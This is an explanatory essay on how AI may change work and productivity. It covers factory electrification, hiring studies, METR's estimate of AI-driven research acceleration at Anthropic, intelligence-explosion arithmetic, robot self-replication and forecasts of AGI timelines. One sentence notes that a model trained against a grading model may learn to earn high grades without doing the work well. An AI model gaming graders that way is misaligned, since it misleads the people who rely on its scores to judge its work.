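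The high value of automating a weak link also gives people a reason to work on it. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. Figure's plan to spend a billion dollars on videos of chores is an example of such investment. Investment doesn't guarantee success, but it makes it less likely that some tasks will always need humans.

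### How factories adapted to electricity

American factories took decades to switch to electric power. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machines. The share passed half by about 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the decade that followed. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that much of the delay came from the need to redesign the factories.

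In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could drive them. Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work, put the whole factory on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

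This history supports the case for redesign, because power was only a small part of most factories' costs. If power was 3% of costs, the formula with σ at 0.5 and no movement of workers gives a gain of about 3% from unlimited free power. Factories gained more than that from the new layouts because these also made it easier to move materials and supervise the work. However, assembly lines and growing markets also raised productivity in the 1920s, so electricity doesn't explain the whole increase.

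The history of factory electrification also gives reason to expect slow gains. Most factory power became electric only about 40 years after the first power stations opened, partly because owners kept using old buildings that still worked. Firms can change software faster than they can replace buildings, but staff and procedures may be as hard to change as buildings.

Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports on interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 US companies. The firms that seemed to do best had reorganised work around AI, for example by having programmers also help design products and talk to customers. But automation ordered by senior management often stalled because it relied on experts who didn't want to build their own replacements. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the sample was not random.

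### From faster tasks to jobs and productivity

When AI saves workers time on a task, the firm may not benefit. One manager in the Anthropic interviews complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs. Even when people produce more, the next stage of work may not keep up. For example, programmers' output of code grew much faster than their software releases.

The effect on hiring is clearer. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, launched for businesses in January 2023. Firms with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot sooner, so Raymond and Dillon could compare them with similar firms whose reviews came later.

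Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the timing of their review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29% within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Departures and the total number of technical staff did not change. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms also chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees. This fits the O-ring model, in which workers who can do the remaining steps become more valuable. But the data end in June 2025, before most firms used agents, and Dillon works for Microsoft.

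Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated how exposed each of 1,784 listed companies was to AI agents from how its share price moved with weekly growth in agents' use. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed than average had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The difference was concentrated in jobs below senior level, and advertised wages did not drop. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and job advertisements may not lead to hires, but the researchers found no such difference before the release.

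Two-thirds of the companies that Anthropic interviewed said they hired fewer people than they would have without AI, but only two had eliminated a job entirely. Nine had cut contractors, often abroad, whose work was easy to describe and hand over. beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts* reports that in payment records from Ramp, a US financial platform, online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% of business spending in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers rose from nothing to 2.85%. The comparison starts a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not have caused the whole fall in freelance spending. Some freelance work has also grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

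AI's effects on the whole labour market are still small. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% in the least exposed. For workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and risen by 2.0% in the least exposed.

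Economists disagree about whether AI caused that difference. The lab's review cites a Danish study that found the same pattern among young workers, but found no link to whether their employers encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Raymond and Dillon's comparison avoids some of these problems, but it covers only programmers and other technical staff at large firms.

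AI has no clear effect yet in national productivity statistics. The Stanford lab found no break in productivity growth as of May 2026. It also checked 12 indicators for signs that AI was transforming the US economy, and found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two indicators with strong evidence is capital's share of income, which was already rising long before generative AI.

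These results fit the weak-link model, but they also fit slow adoption. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, AI adds so little in the first few years that nobody could distinguish the gain from ordinary variation in productivity. The statistics also cover little of the period when firms have used agents heavily. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models, rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

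## Whether these limits will fall quickly

Some researchers expect that within a few years machines will do nearly all the tasks that now hold the economy back because machines can't do them. They argue that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that faster research will make models more reliable and better at seeing, as well as better at tests. Better software would then give robots the skill they lack, and factories would build robots in enormous numbers.

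Even if one of the last steps in this chain failed and robots stayed clumsy, dependable software could still do much of the computer work that Jones and Tonetti estimate makes up a third of US GDP.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on training and computing power, reviewed unreleased models' scores, and held about 15 staff interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the summary reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

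Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

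The cause of Anthropic's acceleration affects how long it will last. If it came from more hiring and spending, it will level off when the budget does, but if it came from AI, each new model could speed up work on the next. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

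Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's judgment deserves some weight, since METR saw the evidence and had expected no substantial acceleration, but readers have to take it on trust.

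### Why researchers feel faster than their company

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They could be compatible with a twofold speed-up overall, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long. The unchanged part may include waiting for results, as when a researcher sets up an experiment in an afternoon and then waits a week for the training run.

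Such numbers are also easy to misjudge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter test for a claim of fourfold productivity. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. Redwood Research thought in April that the claim was very unlikely to pass this test.

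OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds, a large gain but far less than twelvefold.

Agents working alone have achieved less. In July, METR had six models attempt a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People had spent about $2,500 in labour for each 1% improvement. The models started from a program that experts had already optimised 78 times, so this was a hard test, and stronger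 models have appeared since.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A doubled pace would bring forward the date at which agents become dependable, but it would not by itself produce an explosion. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) set out the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is all the research effort so far, then:

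S is proportional to R^r

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, each year's effort is proportional to S, and each doubling of S takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 6.3 years at an r of 1.2, 2.5 years at 3.6, and nearly 18,000 years at 0.4. The evidence slightly favours acceleration but does not rule out a stall.

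The formula also assumes that researchers can do without more computing power. If they need experiments as well as ideas, the number of experiments they can run on their limited supply of chips will limit progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as more data arrived, and says it isn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

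Some forecasters expected progress to slow by now or soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from March, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing budgets. A company can increase its reinforcement learning spending fiftyfold by going from 1% of the budget to 50%, but after that it can at most double the share. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview could be temporary if it came from an unusually large model. After the later internal models, METR considered a lasting change in Anthropic's trend more plausible than a single jump, which is evidence against that suggestion.

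### From checkable tasks to ordinary work

METR itself gives the main reason to doubt that this progress will make agents dependable at work. It warns, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones. Lee notes that in a workplace the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well.

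Progress has carried over to some neighbouring skills, as the rapid rise in BabyVision scores shows. Anthropic says that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. This is encouraging because vague instructions are normal in office work. But the figure is the company's own and unaudited, and even a vaguely described program can be tested by running it, which is not true of much office work.

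Developers can also train models on work that has no single right answer by having another model grade the work against a written list of criteria. This greatly widens the range of tasks they can train on, but the model being trained may learn to get high grades without doing the work well, and the grading model misses some kinds of mistakes.

Slow feedback is a different problem from unclear feedback. If it takes a year to find out whether a pricing decision was right, a developer can still test 10,000 decisions in one year by making them all at once, but would need to find 10,000 firms willing to let an AI set their prices. Simulated customers are cheaper, but the model would then learn how simulated customers behave rather than real ones, as Fetch Robotics found with its simulated warehouse workers.

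Success inside an AI company may also depend on a level of spending that other firms won't match. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the median company in Ramp's records spends less than $20 per employee a month. Prices fall quickly, so cost is probably a temporary barrier.

### Models that don't learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that the main obstacle is that models cannot learn from experience at work. A new employee may be of little use for months, then becomes valuable by learning the firm's habits and noticing his own mistakes. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same however long a customer uses it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written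 notes to the next one, which would teach no one to play, however good the notes were.

One reply is that notes and a long memory can largely replace learning on the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that learning on the job may not be a barrier, because models bring so much general knowledge and can read so much about the task. This seems right for many facts about a firm, such as which supplier deducts refunds. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. An employee who reads and writes 10,000 words a day would fill it in 75 working days, after which the model would have to summarise or search its records.

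Notes probably work less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. The language models that controlled a simulated humanoid kept notes from practice and still couldn't load the washing machine. But they lacked basic control of the hands, so their failure is weak evidence about whether notes would help an agent already competent at office work.

Developers could instead retrain the model on its experience at work, which would improve every copy at once. But a model that many firms share can't be trained on each firm's confidential records, so the firms would need separate versions, and each version would need testing again.

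In December 2025, Patel also argued that AI companies would have little reason to pay for special training in spreadsheets and web browsers if they were close to a model that learned like a person. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training a model once to use a spreadsheet costs little per customer when millions benefit, even if the model could have learned at each office. Patel's better point is that most jobs involve hundreds of small skills specific to one workplace, and nobody will build a training course for each.

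He expects learning on the job to improve gradually, with no single breakthrough. In the June essay he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

### Robots that build robots

Faster AI research helps robotics most where the missing part is software. Better models could write more realistic simulators, design cheaper hands and learn more from each hour of recorded practice, but a 1,000-hour endurance test would still take 1,000 hours. A company can find faults sooner by running 100 robots side by side, but it has to build them first.

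In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how AI could get round this without robots at first. It would tell each human worker what to do next and redesign factories around them, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might double in number within days or weeks.

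The tenfold gain is hard to believe for many kinds of work. The biology trial suggested that novices are still slow even with expert instructions, and experienced bricklayers need little instruction. Factories with poor scheduling would gain far more than building sites with good foremen.

The yearly doubling depends on how quickly machines can produce equipment worth as much as themselves. Suppose robots, factories and mines worth $300 billion produce $100 billion of new equipment a year, after repairs, and the owners reinvest all of it. The stock grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years. To double in one year, it would have to produce $300 billion of new equipment. Robots that work day and night could raise output substantially, since most factories stand idle for part of the week, but mines, power stations and chip plants are slow to build and already run around the clock.

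Factories can grow very quickly when somebody is determined to pay. The United States built fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, doubling production about every 15 months. It did this largely by converting existing plants, with the government ready to buy everything they made. Car factories could be converted to build robots in the same way. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and one car weighs as much as 20 or more humanoids, but precise gears, motors and hands would run short long before steel did.

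Shipments of humanoid robots are growing faster than aircraft production did, but from a much smaller base. If they keep growing 3.5-fold a year from the 62,500 expected in China in 2026, they will reach a billion a year in about eight years. If they double each year, it will take 14 years. Such growth would require far more customers with work for the robots. A robot that runs 1,000 hours a year at 40% of human speed does about a fifth of a full-time employee's work, so even a million robots would replace only about 200,000 people.

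### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate the invention of new methods, the building of products, the first use of those products, and the slow changes in organisations and laws that follow. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the others.

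Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, two more to turn into a product and six to spread through an industry. Doubling the speed of invention shortens the process from ten years to nine. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speed of inventing methods there has doubled, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept without changing much of their argument.

They also think that in work where mistakes have serious consequences, developers learn what goes wrong mainly by deploying systems gradually. Waymo's experience with the power cut and the closed freeway lanes fits this view well.

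But AI could also take over some of the slow steps. An agent that cleans a firm's records, writes the new procedure and trains the staff would shorten the six years in the example. And a system that does a job exactly as the previous employee did it needs much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. The best counterargument is that somebody still has to take responsibility. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* adds that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. That reluctance may fade quickly, though, if a competitor takes the risk and profits.

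Narayanan and Kapoor later argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (May 2025) that no single level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), would bring sudden economic effects when a model reached it. Their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* clarifies that "normal" doesn't mean minor, and that they are offering a different account of how technology works, not just a later date for the same events.

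### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, expects much faster change. Its leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own research within about two years. The forecast dates then moved later, but the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published in April 2026, moved them earlier again. These dates are for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.

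The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks about something much harder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree such a system exists. The Institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does.

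| Forecaster | Event | Assumption | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI can replace an AI project's coding staff | none | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | the same | none | mid-2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any office job as easily as a person | none | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | it happens before 2100 | 2047 |
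| Experts, April–May 2026 | the same | it happens before 2100 | 2050 |

A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so the date without the assumption would be even later. The word "every" also matters, because an AI could outperform the best lawyers, accountants and programmers for 20 years and still not count if it was a mediocre psychotherapist.

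The forecasts could therefore all be right if AI replaced programmers in 2029 and took another two decades to reach the last occupation. Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect a shorter wait, because they think automated coding speeds up the research that solves the remaining problems. The disagreement is largely about the value of r and how well skills carry over from coding to other work.

All these forecasts came before METR's study, which surprised several people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated. By November, his extrapolation of Anthropic's data had Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly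 all of it by the end of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. This is a reason to make the experts' dates earlier, but by less than it seems, since benchmark scores have been a poor guide to paid work.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

In November 2025, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but would stop being one if a "strong AGI" arrived and spread within the decade. They also agreed that most benchmarks would soon saturate, while AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They disagree about whether strong AGI is near and what it could do.

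A similar confusion affects judgments of *AI 2027*. The newsletter thezvi says that METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be true, because thezvi is describing how fast Anthropic's scores are rising, while Naam is describing how much work OpenAI's and Google's agents can complete without failing.

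There is a dispute over whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold in the company's own safety rules. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of its report expressed less certainty, as Brinsa recounts, and METR calculated from it that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Whether 1.97 counts as two is a matter of wording, but Anthropic holds most of the evidence needed to establish how much of the speed-up came from AI. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating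 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Naam claims that the gap between tests and real work is growing. OpenAI could help test this by giving its newest model the same tasks that agents received in March, with the same files and instructions, and having the same people judge the results. Reusing the tasks would rule out the effect of changes in the kinds of task that staff delegate.
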